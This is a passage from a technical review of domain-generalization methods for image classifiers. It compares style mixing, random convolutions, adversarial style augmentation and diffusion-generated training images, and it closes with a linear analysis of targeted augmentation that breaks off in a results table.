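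Mixing the statistics after the first three of the network's four blocks gave 82.8% accuracy on PACS, compared with 79.5% for plain training. Mixing after the fourth block as well cut accuracy to 75.6%, because the statistics of that block carry information about the class, which mixing corrupts.

### Random filters

RandConv doesn't need a second image. A convolution computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the pixels around the old one, and in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) repeatedly draw the weights at random during training. The filter covers k by k pixels, with k chosen from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the weights have variance 1/(3k²), which keeps the overall contrast roughly constant.

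A one-pixel filter only recolours the image. The new red value might be 0.6 times the old red minus 0.3 times the old green plus 0.5 times the old blue. Larger filters also change the texture. Shapes mostly survive because the filter applies the same weights everywhere, so two patches that looked alike still do. But a seven-by-seven-pixel filter can destroy details smaller than itself. *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that large filters distort the content and that a single convolution offers too little variety. It proposes a block of random convolutions that varies contrast as well as texture.

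On digits, RandConv did about as well as the trained generators. After training on MNIST, it averaged 72.9% on the four unseen collections, or 74.6% with ordinary augmentations added, while L2D reached 74.5% and PDEN 74.8%. RandConv's gain was somewhat smaller, though, because the plain network of Xu and colleagues scored 53.5% rather than 49.3%. Recolouring only 10% of the training images with one-pixel filters was enough to reach 69.2%. Random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation reached only 57.0%, probably because they keep the digit grey and brighter than its background, whereas a random filter can colour or invert it.

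On PACS, with three source domains and the older network AlexNet, RandConv raised average accuracy from 66.6% to 70.5%. Almost all of this gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 69.7%. Xu and colleagues then added a loss that penalises the network for making different predictions on three filtered versions of the same image. Accuracy on sketches rose further, to 72.0%, but accuracy on photos fell from 86.6% to 81.8%. Texture is a useful cue in photos, so a network that learns to ignore it classifies them less accurately.

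### Style transfer as a baseline

Papers on specialised methods often compare them with plain training and leave out simple style transfer. Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021) included it in *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*. They trained AdaIN on the source domains only and used it to give images in a batch the style of others, from the same domain or a different one. They also added the restyled images to four specialised methods: DDAIG, DG-MMLD, Epi-FCR and a rotation method. DG-MMLD groups images by style and aligns the groups' features. Epi-FCR trains each part of the network alongside another part unsuited to the current domain. The rotation method adds a side task of recognising how far an image has been turned. The table gives average accuracy in per cent with ResNet-18.

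| Method | PACS | PACS with style transfer | Office-Home | Office-Home with style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 78.5 | 84.3 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| DDAIG | 79.7 | 83.6 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| DG-MMLD | 81.8 | 82.7 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Epi-FCR | 81.5 | 82.2 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| Rotation | 80.6 | 83.8 | 62.6 | 63.9 |

Plain training with style transfer beat every specialised method on both benchmarks. Most specialised methods also improved with the restyled images, but none beat plain training with the same images, except the rotation method, which did so by 0.3 points with AlexNet on PACS. Cappio Borlino and colleagues obtained only 79.7% from DDAIG's published code, well below the 83.1% in the DDAIG paper, but plain training with style transfer reached 84.3%, higher than either.

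The failure of the combinations is weaker evidence than the strength of the baseline, because DDAIG, DG-MMLD and Epi-FCR kept the settings their inventors had chosen for images without style transfer, and new settings might have helped. Style transfer also needs tuning, since a restyled image replaced the original with probability 0.9 on PACS but only 0.1 on Office-Home.

This success seems to conflict with L2A-OT's test on digits, where translating images between source domains with StarGAN added only 0.1 points. One likely reason for the difference is that StarGAN, even when it works well, only adds more images of the same domains. AdaIN copies the statistics of a single image, so it can produce images that belong to none of those domains, such as a photo of a dog with the statistics of a cartoon.

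*Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (Somavarapu, Ma and Kira, 2020) provides some support for this explanation. Its method reached 84.6% on PACS, whether the styles came from the other source domains or from a large collection of paintings. Borrowing styles only within a domain, such as from one photo to another, still gave 83.5%. On sketches, this within-domain version scored 77.8%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary augmentation with colour jitter. So the method can help without moving an image into a different domain.

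The networks also differed. The PACS classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, and Somavarapu and colleagues measured how strongly such a network relies on texture, using images with the shape of one class and the texture of another. Among the images the network assigned to either class, it classified 8.6% by shape when trained with colour jitter and 29.1% when style transfer was added. A simple classifier attached to the network's features could still identify the texture 99% of the time, so the network kept the texture information but relied on it less. A digit network trained from scratch has no texture bias from ImageNet to correct. Separating the two explanations would require running AdaIN on Digits-DG and StarGAN on PACS.

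### An adversary with six numbers

Random style changes also offer a way to find out what went wrong with adversarial augmentation. It could have been the search for harmful changes, or it could have been making that search pixel by pixel. Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation*, keep the search and drop the pixels. Their method, AdvStyle (unrelated to AdvST), computes the mean and standard deviation of each of an image's three colour channels, six numbers in all. It moves them one step in the direction that raises the loss:

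μ⁺ = μ + η∇_μ L and σ⁺ = σ + η∇_σ L.

AdvStyle then rebuilds the image as x⁺ = σ⁺ · (x − μ)/σ + μ⁺ and trains on both the original and the rebuilt image. It can only change the brightness and contrast of whole colour channels, which prevents speckle and keeps most labels correct without a distance penalty.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks on GTAV, street scenes rendered by a video game, and tested them on three collections of real street photos: Cityscapes, BDD-100K and Mapillary. The table gives ResNet-50's mean intersection over union, in per cent, averaged over the three collections. The pixel adversary is their version of Volpi and colleagues' method.

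| Augmentation | Alone | With colour jitter and blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 27.4 |
| Pixel adversary | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Random noise on the six numbers | – | 33.1 |
| MixStyle applied to the image | – | 34.6 |
| AdvStyle | 35.3 | 37.4 |
| AdvStyle and pixel adversary | – | 38.2 |

The pixel space was a large part of the problem. Without other augmentations, the adversary gained 4.6 points when it changed pixels and 12.4 when it changed the six numbers. The adversarial search also helped, because AdvStyle beat random noise on the same six numbers by 4.3 points. With jitter and blur, even the pixel adversary did slightly better than that random noise, and combining the pixel adversary with AdvStyle gave the best score. Zhong and colleagues did not test random noise on pixels, so the comparison is incomplete.

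The choice of transformation can matter more than using an adversary. On the single-source digit test, RandConv, which has no adversary, averaged 72.9%, compared with 66.0% for AdvStyle and 54.6% for the method of Volpi and colleagues. AdvStyle changes each colour channel as a whole, while RandConv's random filters also mix the channels and alter texture. Training with AdvStyle also takes almost twice as long as plain training.

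Kim and Han (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization*, apply a similar adversary to the statistics inside the classifier. The adversary pushes each image's style towards a randomly chosen wrong class and stops once the probability of the right class drops below 0.8. Strong style changes distort the features, so Kim and Han blend the altered content with the original. With ResNet-18, average accuracy on DomainNet rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, although accuracy on its real photos fell from 57.9% to 56.8%.

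### How many styles, and which ones?

Researchers who use style transfer disagree about how many style images to use and where to get them. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) tested these choices one at a time. They restyled GTAV scenes with AdaIN, trained a ResNet-18 three times for most settings, and tested it on the same three collections of real photos.

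They first compared different numbers of styles. Earlier work had used as few as 8 or 15 paintings. With 15, style transfer beat plain training but had no clear advantage over ordinary colour jitter. Making three restyled versions of each scene from the same 15 paintings helped. Making only one version of each scene, with styles drawn from 10,000 paintings, helped more and raised the score to 32.5%, compared with 23.1% for a network with none of these augmentations.

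Eisenhardt and colleagues then sorted paintings by the complexity of their texture, because an earlier study had found it useful to discard very simple and very intricate ones. With 10,000 paintings in each group, the scores were 32.1% for low complexity and 32.2% for both medium and high. Scores varied by up to 0.9 points between runs, so the test could have missed a small effect. They think complexity stops mattering once the pool is large, which is plausible, but they didn't repeat the comparison with a small pool.

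The most surprising result was that styles from paintings gave a higher average score than styles from GTAV itself or from Cityscapes, BDD-100K and Mapillary photos, whether those three photo datasets were used separately or together. Paintings did better even though using the photos amounts to domain adaptation, since they come from the domains where the network is tested.

The target's own styles did not give the best result, which suggests that variety matters more than resemblance to the target, perhaps because variety teaches the network to rely less on texture. AdvStyle's images also support this explanation. Zhong and colleagues found that AdvStyle reduced the average difference between the colour histograms of GTAV and the real photos by only 5%, from 0.417 to 0.395, while the network's score rose by ten points.

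Realism may still matter. AdaIN copies only a few statistics, so a game scene with the statistics of a Cityscapes photo is still far from realistic. Street photos also resemble each other more than paintings do, so the experiment changed both variety and closeness to the target. The choice of style can also matter when there are few to choose from. When Somavarapu and colleagues held out sketches, borrowing styles from cartoons gave 79.6%, but borrowing them from photos gave only 74.0%. Cartoons have flat areas and drawn outlines, much like sketches. Varying the right properties seems more important than making each image look like something from the target domain.

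Another argument for taking styles from paintings is that it avoids using real photos. The survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) objects to methods that borrow styles from real photos when the task is to go from synthetic to real images, because the training data are supposed to contain no real photos.

Eisenhardt and colleagues combined their findings in a recipe called StyleMixDG. It uses 10,000 paintings, several restyled versions of each scene, colour jitter, and one original image for every four restyled ones. Adding the other components to the 10,000 paintings raised the ResNet-18 score from 32.5% to 34.4%. With ResNet-50, the full recipe scored 39.5%, compared with 24.8% for plain training.

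Much of this benefit can come from colour alone. In a test with a different segmentation network built on ResNet-50, plain training scored 31.5%, colour jitter 37.9% and StyleMixDG 40.7%, so jitter alone provided 70% of StyleMixDG's gain. With a vision transformer of similar size, the scores were 35.1%, 36.5% and 40.0%, and jitter provided only 27%. Eisenhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that transformers rely less on texture. For an ordinary convolutional network, a developer should probably try jitter first, then check whether style transfer adds enough to justify restyling the whole dataset.

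### What a change of style leaves alone

All these methods keep each object roughly where it was. They can turn a photo of a cow in a meadow into an oil painting, but they don't change the cow's pose or move it to a beach. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them can still do so if the grass keeps its shape and position. Stain colour jitter on pathology slides has the same limit, because it doesn't change the arrangement of the cells.

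Cappio Borlino and colleagues found that style transfer left average accuracy almost unchanged on VLCS, at 72.3% with it and 72.5% without it. The photo collections in VLCS differ in viewpoint and lighting, and one shows single objects while the others show whole scenes. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that AdvStyle can't produce rain or snow, since neither is only a matter of colour statistics.

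Scores for individual classes in street scenes are similarly uneven. With StyleMixDG on ResNet-50, the score rose from 44.6% to 80.2% for roads and from 46.0% to 72.9% for buildings, but only from 28.6% to 32.0% for traffic lights. The score for trains fell from 3.5% to 2.8%. Style transfer can blur small objects or remove the texture that distinguishes two classes, and it can't add examples of a rare class.

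Few researchers have tried to vary the rest. Schwonberg and Gottschalk reviewed more than 40 methods for street scenes, and only one alters shapes, by stretching small regions of the image. Methods built on ResNet-101 with ordinary ImageNet pretraining have also nearly stopped improving. The best averaged 48.0% on the three real collections after training on GTAV, only 0.9 points more than the leading method of early 2023. Networks with much larger pretraining reached 68.3%, so the biggest recent gain came from pretraining.

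## Do pretrained image generators supply more realistic domains?

Pretraining on more data can improve the generator as well as the classifier. DDAIG and L2A-OT trained their generators on a few thousand source images, so the generators could not learn what snow looks like unless some of those images showed it. A text-to-image diffusion model has already learned from a huge collection of captioned web images. A developer can prompt it for a dog in the snow or a street at night, and the result can differ from the source images in weather, background and layout as well as colour.

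### How a prompt becomes a picture

Stable Diffusion, the generator in most of this work, represents a picture as a compressed array of numbers, z₀. Training mixes this array with random noise ε:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

As the step number t rises, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the last steps are almost pure noise. A network receives the noisy array, the step number and a caption, and learns to predict the noise. Its prediction ε̂ gives an estimate of the clean picture:

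ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t.

Suppose one number in the array is 1, its noise is 0.5 and ᾱ_t is 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and correctly predicting the noise recovers the original value, (1.1 − 0.3)/0.8 = 1. When there is a lot of noise, the estimate is rough, so the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, typically over 30 to 50 steps. The caption influences every step, including the early ones that determine the layout.

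The same network can edit a real photo. The SDEdit method adds noise to the photo, stops partway, and then removes the noise, guided by a new caption. Adding a little noise preserves the composition but allows only small changes, while adding enough to turn the photo into a watercolour may also change the object.

### Prompts that name a class and a setting

The simplest method is to use a prompt such as "a sketch of an elephant". In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) used such prompts to edit training images and to generate new ones from text alone. They trained a ResNet-50 on each domain in turn and tested it on the others. They also tried real web pictures, which they retrieved from the generator's training data with the same prompts. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

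| Added images | PACS | Office-Home | NICO++ | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| L2D | 68.9 | 58.4 | 65.2 | 24.8 |
| Edits of training images (SDEdit) | 76.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 31.9 |
| New images from text | 83.7 | 67.6 | 71.5 | 40.8 |
| Retrieved web images | 82.9 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 31.1 |

The diffusion model helped on all four benchmarks, while L2D's source-trained generator helped only on PACS. Newly generated images did better than edited ones, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that an edited image often stays too close to the original. Two editing tools that are more elaborate than SDEdit did worse on PACS. ControlNet, which preserves outlines, reached 74.5%, and InstructPix2Pix, which follows written instructions, reached 66.8%.

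The gains are much smaller on NICO++, where new images added only 1.6 points. Its domains are photos taken in different settings, such as autumn, dim light, grass or water, and it is the closest of the four benchmarks to a natural shift. Longer prompts from a small language model raised the score for edits to 73.7%, probably because a label like "rock" describes a setting poorly. Those prompts did not help on the other benchmarks, and some were plainly wrong. For the class "computer" in Office-Home's Art domain, the prompt described a man working on a computer with a piece of art on it.

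Changing the background can make a classifier rely on it less without making the classifier more accurate. Yuan and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on objects pasted over backgrounds from their own class or from a random class. With plain training, accuracy was 86.0% on same-class backgrounds and 73.5% on random ones, a gap of 12.5 points. Adding images generated from text halved the gap to 6.2 points, but accuracy fell on both tests, to 75.8% and 69.6%. InstructPix2Pix left a larger gap of 9.3 points but raised accuracy to 88.2% and 78.9%, so it would be the better choice.

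ALIA, which Dunlap and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the choice of settings. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a procedure in which one model captions example images and GPT-4 condenses the captions into a list of settings that don't mention the class, which then become the prompts. In that paper's comparison, the example images come from the target distribution, so ALIA is a form of adaptation there. *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) reports that ALIA raised class-balanced accuracy on Waterbirds by 7% over other augmentations, though adding real data still gave better overall accuracy.

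*Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* criticises ALIA for ignoring the classifier. ALIA does not revise GPT-4's prompts in response to the generated images or the classifier's mistakes. Two newer methods, PAPT and PAPT++, put an adversary inside the diffusion model instead.

### PAPT: learning styles that have no name

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* that some styles are too abstract to describe. Their method, PAPT, first presented at a conference in 2025, keeps the diffusion model fixed and learns part of the prompt. The generator receives a prompt as a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. PAPT adjusts some of these vectors directly, so they need not match any real word.

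The method first learns one vector per class, using the source images and the ordinary denoising loss. It then builds a bank of styles, starting with three described in words, such as watercolour, oil painting and pixelated. To add a style, it generates pictures from "a photo of a * in the style of †", where * is the class vector and † is a new style vector. The new vector should keep the class recognisable while making the picture's style unlike any already in the bank.

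The style part of the loss is

L_domain = Σᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the picture belongs to stored style i. Minimising it is supposed to make every pᵢ small, but the probabilities add up to 1. With three stored styles, a picture equally similar to all of them has a loss of −3.3. A picture that belongs to one of them with 98% probability, and to the others with 1% each, has a loss of −9.2. As printed, the formula therefore favours a picture that clearly resembles one stored style, a loophole much like the one in DDAIG's domain loss.

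The table shows what each stage contributed to accuracy, in per cent, with a ResNet-18.

| Training images | PACS, all sources | PACS, photos as source | PACS, sketches as source | VLCS, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 46.6 | 34.0 | 27.5 | 62.0 |
| Plus "a photo of a [class]" | 58.8 | 40.2 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Plus learned classes and styles named in words | 66.3 | 55.6 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
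| Plus one learned style | 70.2 | 58.7 | 77.6 | 72.5 |
| Plus further learned styles | 72.7 | 62.1 | 80.3 | 73.4 |

Nearly half of the gain on PACS and more than half on VLCS came from generated photos of each class, before PAPT had learned anything. The adversarial styles added 6.4 points on PACS and 4.3 on VLCS, where AdaIN style transfer did not help.

The choice of starting styles had little effect on accuracy. Replacing the first list with either ink drawing, cyber art and realism, or printmaking, line art and pastel, changed PACS accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

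### PAPT++: steering towards hard images

PAPT searches for new styles without checking whether they are difficult for the classifier. In *PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the classifier's mistakes guide the search. The adversary now changes the generator's weights instead of the prompt, which is always "a photo of a [class]". It does this through LoRA, which adds a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a LoRA correction of rank 4, the setting used here, takes 8,000 numbers, while adjusting the matrix freely takes a million.

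The first stage makes 32 reference images per class. It rewards the generator for pictures that match their prompt, as scored by a model trained on human preferences, and penalises it when pictures of one class have similar features. With the penalty, pictures of eyeglasses varied in viewpoint, frame and background, whereas without it most showed similar frames from the front against a colourful blur.

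In the second stage, the generator and classifier take turns for eight rounds.

1. With the classifier fixed, adjust the generator to minimise L_den − λ · L_risk.
2. Generate 16 new images per class.
3. Train the classifier on the source images and the generated ones.

L_risk is the classifier's average loss on generated images, so the generator learns to make images that the classifier gets wrong. The gradient runs from the classifier's loss back through the image and the last denoising steps to the LoRA weights. Backpropagating through all 50 steps would take a lot of computation, so the method starts with the last step and adds earlier ones as training proceeds.

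L_den is meant to stop the generator from raising the loss by producing images of something else. It measures how well the altered generator can still predict noise added to the reference images. This discourages weight changes that would make the generator worse at denoising the references, but it does not check the new images.

Xu and colleagues prove that a low L_den limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference images to the generated ones, a measure of how poorly the generator accounts for the references. In this direction, the divergence stays small as long as the generator can produce pictures like the references. If half of its output matched them perfectly and the other half were meaningless, the divergence would be at most ln 2, or about 0.69, so the constraint does not rule out a large share of bad images.

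They also bound the loss on the target domain:

target loss ≤ worst-case loss over permitted generators + L_max · ρ.

L_max is the largest possible loss. ρ measures how far the target lies from anything a permitted generator can produce, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the classes. If L_max is 5 and ρ is 0.3, the last term is 1.5, which is close to the loss of 1.95 from guessing evenly among seven classes. Measuring ρ, like measuring Volpi and colleagues' radius, requires target data, but a generator trained on web pictures is more likely to come near the target than a method that alters pixels.

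### What the adversary adds

PAPT++ averaged 73.4% on PACS and 74.2% on VLCS with a ResNet-18, and 65.4% on Office-Home with a ResNet-50. These averages are 0.7, 0.8 and 3.3 points higher than PAPT's. The gains over plain training are much larger, at 26.8 points on PACS and 10.9 on Office-Home, but they are measured against weak baselines. With the same types of network, Yuan and colleagues obtained 58.7% on PACS and 61.9% on Office-Home from plain training, which would reduce the gains to 14.7 and 3.4 points.

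The table shows the results when Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method. The last column gives the share of generated PACS images that CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, assigned to the intended class. All figures are percentages.

| Version | PACS | VLCS | CLIP agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference stage | 70.7 | 71.6 | – |
| No diversity penalty | 68.2 | 72.0 | – |
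| Reference images only | 67.5 | 71.4 | 90.3 |
| No guidance from the classifier | 72.7 | 72.3 | 93.1 |
| No L_den | 70.7 | 71.7 | 61.8 |
| Full PAPT++ | 73.4 | 74.2 | 87.5 |

Guidance from the classifier, the main new idea, added 0.8 points on PACS and 2.0 on VLCS. Variety among the references mattered far more on PACS, where removing only the diversity penalty lowered the result by 5.3 points. This drop was even larger than the one from removing the whole reference stage, perhaps because rewarding images that people like makes the generator produce similar ones.

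It is also unclear how well the guidance works as an attack. It raised the guiding classifier's average loss only from 0.78 to 0.79, while the loss of a separate ResNet-50 rose from 6.05 to 6.70. A loss of 0.79 corresponds to a probability of about 45% for the right class, and a loss of 6.70 to about 0.1%, which is a surprisingly large difference between two networks given the same images.

The guidance may also have been too weak on PACS. When Xu and colleagues made λ 250 times as large to compare sampling settings, their best result on PACS was 75.3%, higher than their main result. On VLCS, the best result with the larger λ was only 71.3%.

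PAPT++ also works with several sources, though its lead is smaller there. With three real training domains, it scored 72.4% on Office-Home, compared with 67.0% for plain training and 72.3% for the best competitor in the paper's comparison other than PAPT. On TerraIncognita, which tests a natural shift because the test photos come from wildlife cameras at new locations, it scored 55.2%, a substantial gain over 46.1% for plain training. However, the PAPT paper lists 55.4% for SMOS, an earlier method that the PAPT++ comparison leaves out.

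### Is the target domain still unseen?

A generator trained on web pictures has very probably learned from sketches, cartoons and paintings of dogs. If the training set includes such pictures from the generator, the classifier trains on close copies of the test domain and is no longer generalising from photos to an unknown style. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Stable Diffusion has likely trained on samples resembling several of their test domains.

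The results for individual sources support this objection. In PAPT's first step, adding plain photos raised accuracy by 39 points when the source was sketches but by only 6 when it was photos. The generator supplied information about how photos look, which sketches lack. Yuan and colleagues found similarly large gains when they generated images from text. With sketches as the only real source on PACS, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 90.5%, a higher accuracy than with any other source. With quick doodles as the only source on DomainNet, it rose from 6.9% to 48.4%. Such results are hard to attribute to anything the classifier learned from the doodles.

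PAPT++'s small lead over UDIM on PACS also depends on the sketch results. UDIM, which looks for network weights that can change slightly without reducing accuracy, scored 71.8% overall. With sketches as the source, PAPT++ scored 82.2% and UDIM 65.6%. With paintings, PAPT++ scored 70.0% and UDIM 80.5%, and with cartoons or photos the two were almost equal. Without sketches, PAPT++ would average 70.5% and UDIM 73.9%.

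Yuan and colleagues tried to answer the objection by leaving the test domain out of the edits. To test on sketches, for instance, they edited the source images into the other styles but not into sketches. Average accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 76.0% on PACS and from 71.1% to 70.9% on NICO++. They conclude that the edits help even when the test domain is unknown.

Accuracy changed more for some individual PACS sources than it did on average, and in both directions. With photos as the source, withholding the name lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 57.5%, so edits without it kept about three fifths of the gain over plain training. With sketches as the source, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 80.6%, which is hard to explain and may partly reflect variation between runs. The test also removes only the prompt. The generator's weights still reflect the sketches in its training data, and some of its "cartoons"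 may be close to line drawings. A stricter test would use a generator trained without any sketches.

A developer can reasonably reply that none of this matters if accuracy rises. An app that has to recognise clip art benefits from generated clip art, wherever the generator learned to make it. The methods also don't divide so cleanly, because most of the older ones start from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet and so use outside data too.

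The reply is right about deployment when the web contains pictures like the target. It doesn't justify expecting the same gain on images from a new scanner or with an unusual stain, which may be rare on the web and hard to describe in a prompt. Yuan and colleagues report failures in both situations. The reply also doesn't show that an adversary inside the generator causes the gain. Showing that requires comparing versions that use the same generator, as the test without classifier guidance does.

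### Finding images instead of making them

If the gain comes from adding outside images, real ones might work just as well. Yuan and colleagues found that retrieved web images beat generated ones by 2.5 points on Office-Home and came within a point of them on PACS. For everyday objects in common styles, the generator therefore seems to offer little that its training images could not provide directly.

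Generation did better than retrieval when the task required unusual combinations. On DomainNet it led by 9.7 points. In another test, hair colour and gender were strongly correlated in the training portraits, and the test portraits reversed the correlation. Accuracy was 77.2% with plain training, 77.9% with retrieved portraits and 90.0% with portraits generated from text. A generator can combine a known hair colour with a known kind of face even when there is no captioned photograph of that combination for a search to find.

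Retrieval supplies real images, free of a generator's artefacts, and can be faster once the search system is running. But Yuan and colleagues say it needs more than 200 terabytes of storage, compared with about 8 gigabytes for the generator.

### Wrong labels, repeated pictures and computing time

A generated picture can show the wrong class, the wrong setting or both. Yuan and colleagues used CLIP to rank their images by how well they matched their prompts, then removed the worst 10%, 25% or 50%, but found no consistent improvement. The lowest-ranked "cartoon dogs" were mostly photos of dogs, which still have the right label and can be useful for training.

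The PAPT++ results also suggest that the cleanest labels do not always give the best accuracy. With classifier guidance, CLIP disagreed with the label for about one image in eight, compared with one in fourteen without it, yet accuracy was slightly higher with guidance. Without L_den, disagreement rose to 38% and accuracy fell by nearly 3 points. CLIP also makes mistakes, especially on unusual images, so the true rate of wrong labels is uncertain.

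More synthetic domains don't necessarily help either. In *HIDISC*, Rathore, Gupta and Banerjee (2025) studied a related task in which the test images include classes absent from training. They used GPT-4o to write prompts for settings such as underwater or night-time, and kept only the one or two synthetic domains that differed most from the source and from each other. Even these brought what they call "marginal boosts". Adding more domains raised accuracy on known classes but slowly lowered it on new ones, since all the extra images showed known classes.

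Computing time depends mainly on how many images a method generates. Yuan and colleagues made three to five edits of every training image. Making five edits of each of the 586,575 images in DomainNet would take about 34 days on one processor, at one second per edit. PAPT++ makes 32 reference images and 128 hard images per class, or 1,120 images in total for PACS, but it also generates images at every step of tuning the generator. Rathore and colleagues report that their method needs less than a ninety-sixth of the training computation of its predecessor, which trained on many combinations of synthetic domains.

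Xu and colleagues compared the memory use of eight diffusion-based methods. PAPT++ used 11.7 gigabytes on average and 17.7 at its peak, against 8.0 and 10.5 for PAPT. DomainFusion, a method from 2024, used 4.7 on average and scored 72.40% on Office-Home, against 72.36% for PAPT++. On VLCS the eight methods scored between 77.0% and 81.5%, while plain training scored 77.3%, so a pretrained generator does not guarantee an improvement. None of these methods slows down the finished classifier, because the generator runs only during training.

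## Which features should a synthetic domain change, and which must it keep?

An augmentation can preserve every label and still remove information that a classifier needs in new domains. For example, a text-to-image generator can put an elephant in a Guatemalan forest, and the label "elephant" will still be right. But wild elephants don't live in Guatemala, so the habitat in a real photo is useful evidence about the animal. Training a wildlife classifier on many pictures with random habitats teaches it to ignore that evidence, which could make it worse. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa et al., 2023) works out which features an augmentation should change and which it should leave alone.

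### Four kinds of feature

Their main example is the camera trap, a fixed camera that photographs passing wildlife. Each camera is a domain, and classifiers lose accuracy on cameras that were not in the training data. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) still cites this loss of accuracy as its reason for testing camera-trap models on outside datasets.

Gao and colleagues sort the contents of an image by whether they vary between domains and whether they help to predict the label.

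| | Helps to predict the label | Doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in all domains | The animal | Random noise, such as which way the animal faces |
| Varies between domains | Habitat, such as savanna or forest | Incidental background, such as two trees or three |

The paper calls habitat a "robust" domain-dependent feature and the trees a "spurious" one, while this report uses "useful" and "incidental". The right-hand column describes the whole population of cameras. Among a few training cameras, though, the one with three trees may happen to photograph most of the warthogs, and a classifier can learn that association too. Habitat matters in practice because the animal is often blurred, camouflaged or half hidden.

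Training a generator to fool a domain classifier, as DDAIG does, doesn't distinguish habitat from trees, since both help identify which camera took the photo. DDAIG's label loss preserves habitat only where the label classifier relies on it. In a clear photo of an elephant, replacing the savanna barely affects the label loss and makes the camera harder to identify. The label classifier may then learn to ignore habitat, and do worse on blurred photos where habitat was the best clue. Gao and colleagues make a similar objection to generators that translate images between domains, and they include L2A-OT among the methods that change all domain-dependent features. However, they did not test DDAIG's generator or L2A-OT's.

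"Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations" distinguishes three kinds of augmentation. Generic augmentation, such as mirroring, changes only the noise. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that varies between domains, including useful features such as habitat. Targeted augmentation randomises the incidental features that vary between domains and keeps the useful ones.

### A linear model with three hospitals

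To compare the three, Gao and colleagues analyse a model in which the label is a number. Each domain d has a list of attributes μ_d, drawn at random with variance τ², and each image shows those attributes with added noise of variance σ². The label is

y = β_obj · x_obj + β · μ_d + noise,

where x_obj describes the object and β is zero for every incidental attribute. There are D training domains with unlimited images from each. Every method then learns the object's weights perfectly, so only the weights θ on the domain-dependent features matter. Plain training by least squares gives

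θ = (σ²I + M)⁻¹Mβ, with M = (1/D) · Σ_d μ_d μ_dᵀ.

The matrix M records how the attributes vary together across the training domains. More images from the same domains don't change it.

Suppose a model is trained to predict a tumour score from slides collected at three hospitals. The score depends on how advanced each hospital's cases are, and the slides also differ in three incidental ways.

| Hospital | Stage of disease (useful) | Sharpness | Redness | Darkness |
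|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Sharpness minus redness plus darkness matches the stage exactly in all three hospitals, although no single incidental attribute does. A million more slides from these hospitals would not remove this coincidence. With τ² = 1, σ² = 0.1 and a true weight of 1 on stage, plain training gives stage a weight of 0.70 and each incidental attribute a weight of 0.23 or −0.23.

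Apart from label noise, the mean squared error on new hospitals is σ²‖θ‖² + τ²‖β − θ‖². The table compares this error with the error on new slides from hospitals A, B and C.

| Training | Error on hospitals A, B and C | Error on new hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain or generic augmentation | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Domain-invariant augmentation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Targeted augmentation | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Plain training does best on hospitals in the training data, because the incidental attributes there provide extra clues to the stage of disease. Those clues are useless at new hospitals, where its error is more than four times as large. Generic augmentation doesn't change this, because it leaves all four attributes unchanged. Domain-invariant augmentation removes information about the stage along with the colour and sharpness, so the model has nothing left to predict the stage from.

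Targeted augmentation replaces only the three incidental attributes with random values, which drives their weights to zero. Its error of 0.09 is the lowest that any linear model can reach on new hospitals, because the images show the stage imprecisely. (It reaches this minimum exactly because the stage values in the example have a mean square of 1, equal to τ². Three hospitals would usually give only a rough estimate of the best weight.)

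### The general results

The theorems give the excess error on new domains, beyond that of the best possible linear model, averaged over random choices of the training domains. A convenient unit is

C = τ²γ²‖β‖² / (1 + γ²), with γ² = τ²/σ²,

which is the excess error from ignoring all domain-dependent features. In the hospital example C is 0.91. Let p be the number of domain-dependent attributes and q the number of useful ones among them.

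| Training | Excess error as a share of C |
|---|---|
| Plain or generic augmentation, if D < p | At least 1 − D/p |
| Domain-invariant augmentation | Exactly 1, for any D |
| Targeted augmentation, if D is large enough | At most 1/D + 2(q + 2)·ln(4Dq) / (D(1 + γ²r)²) |

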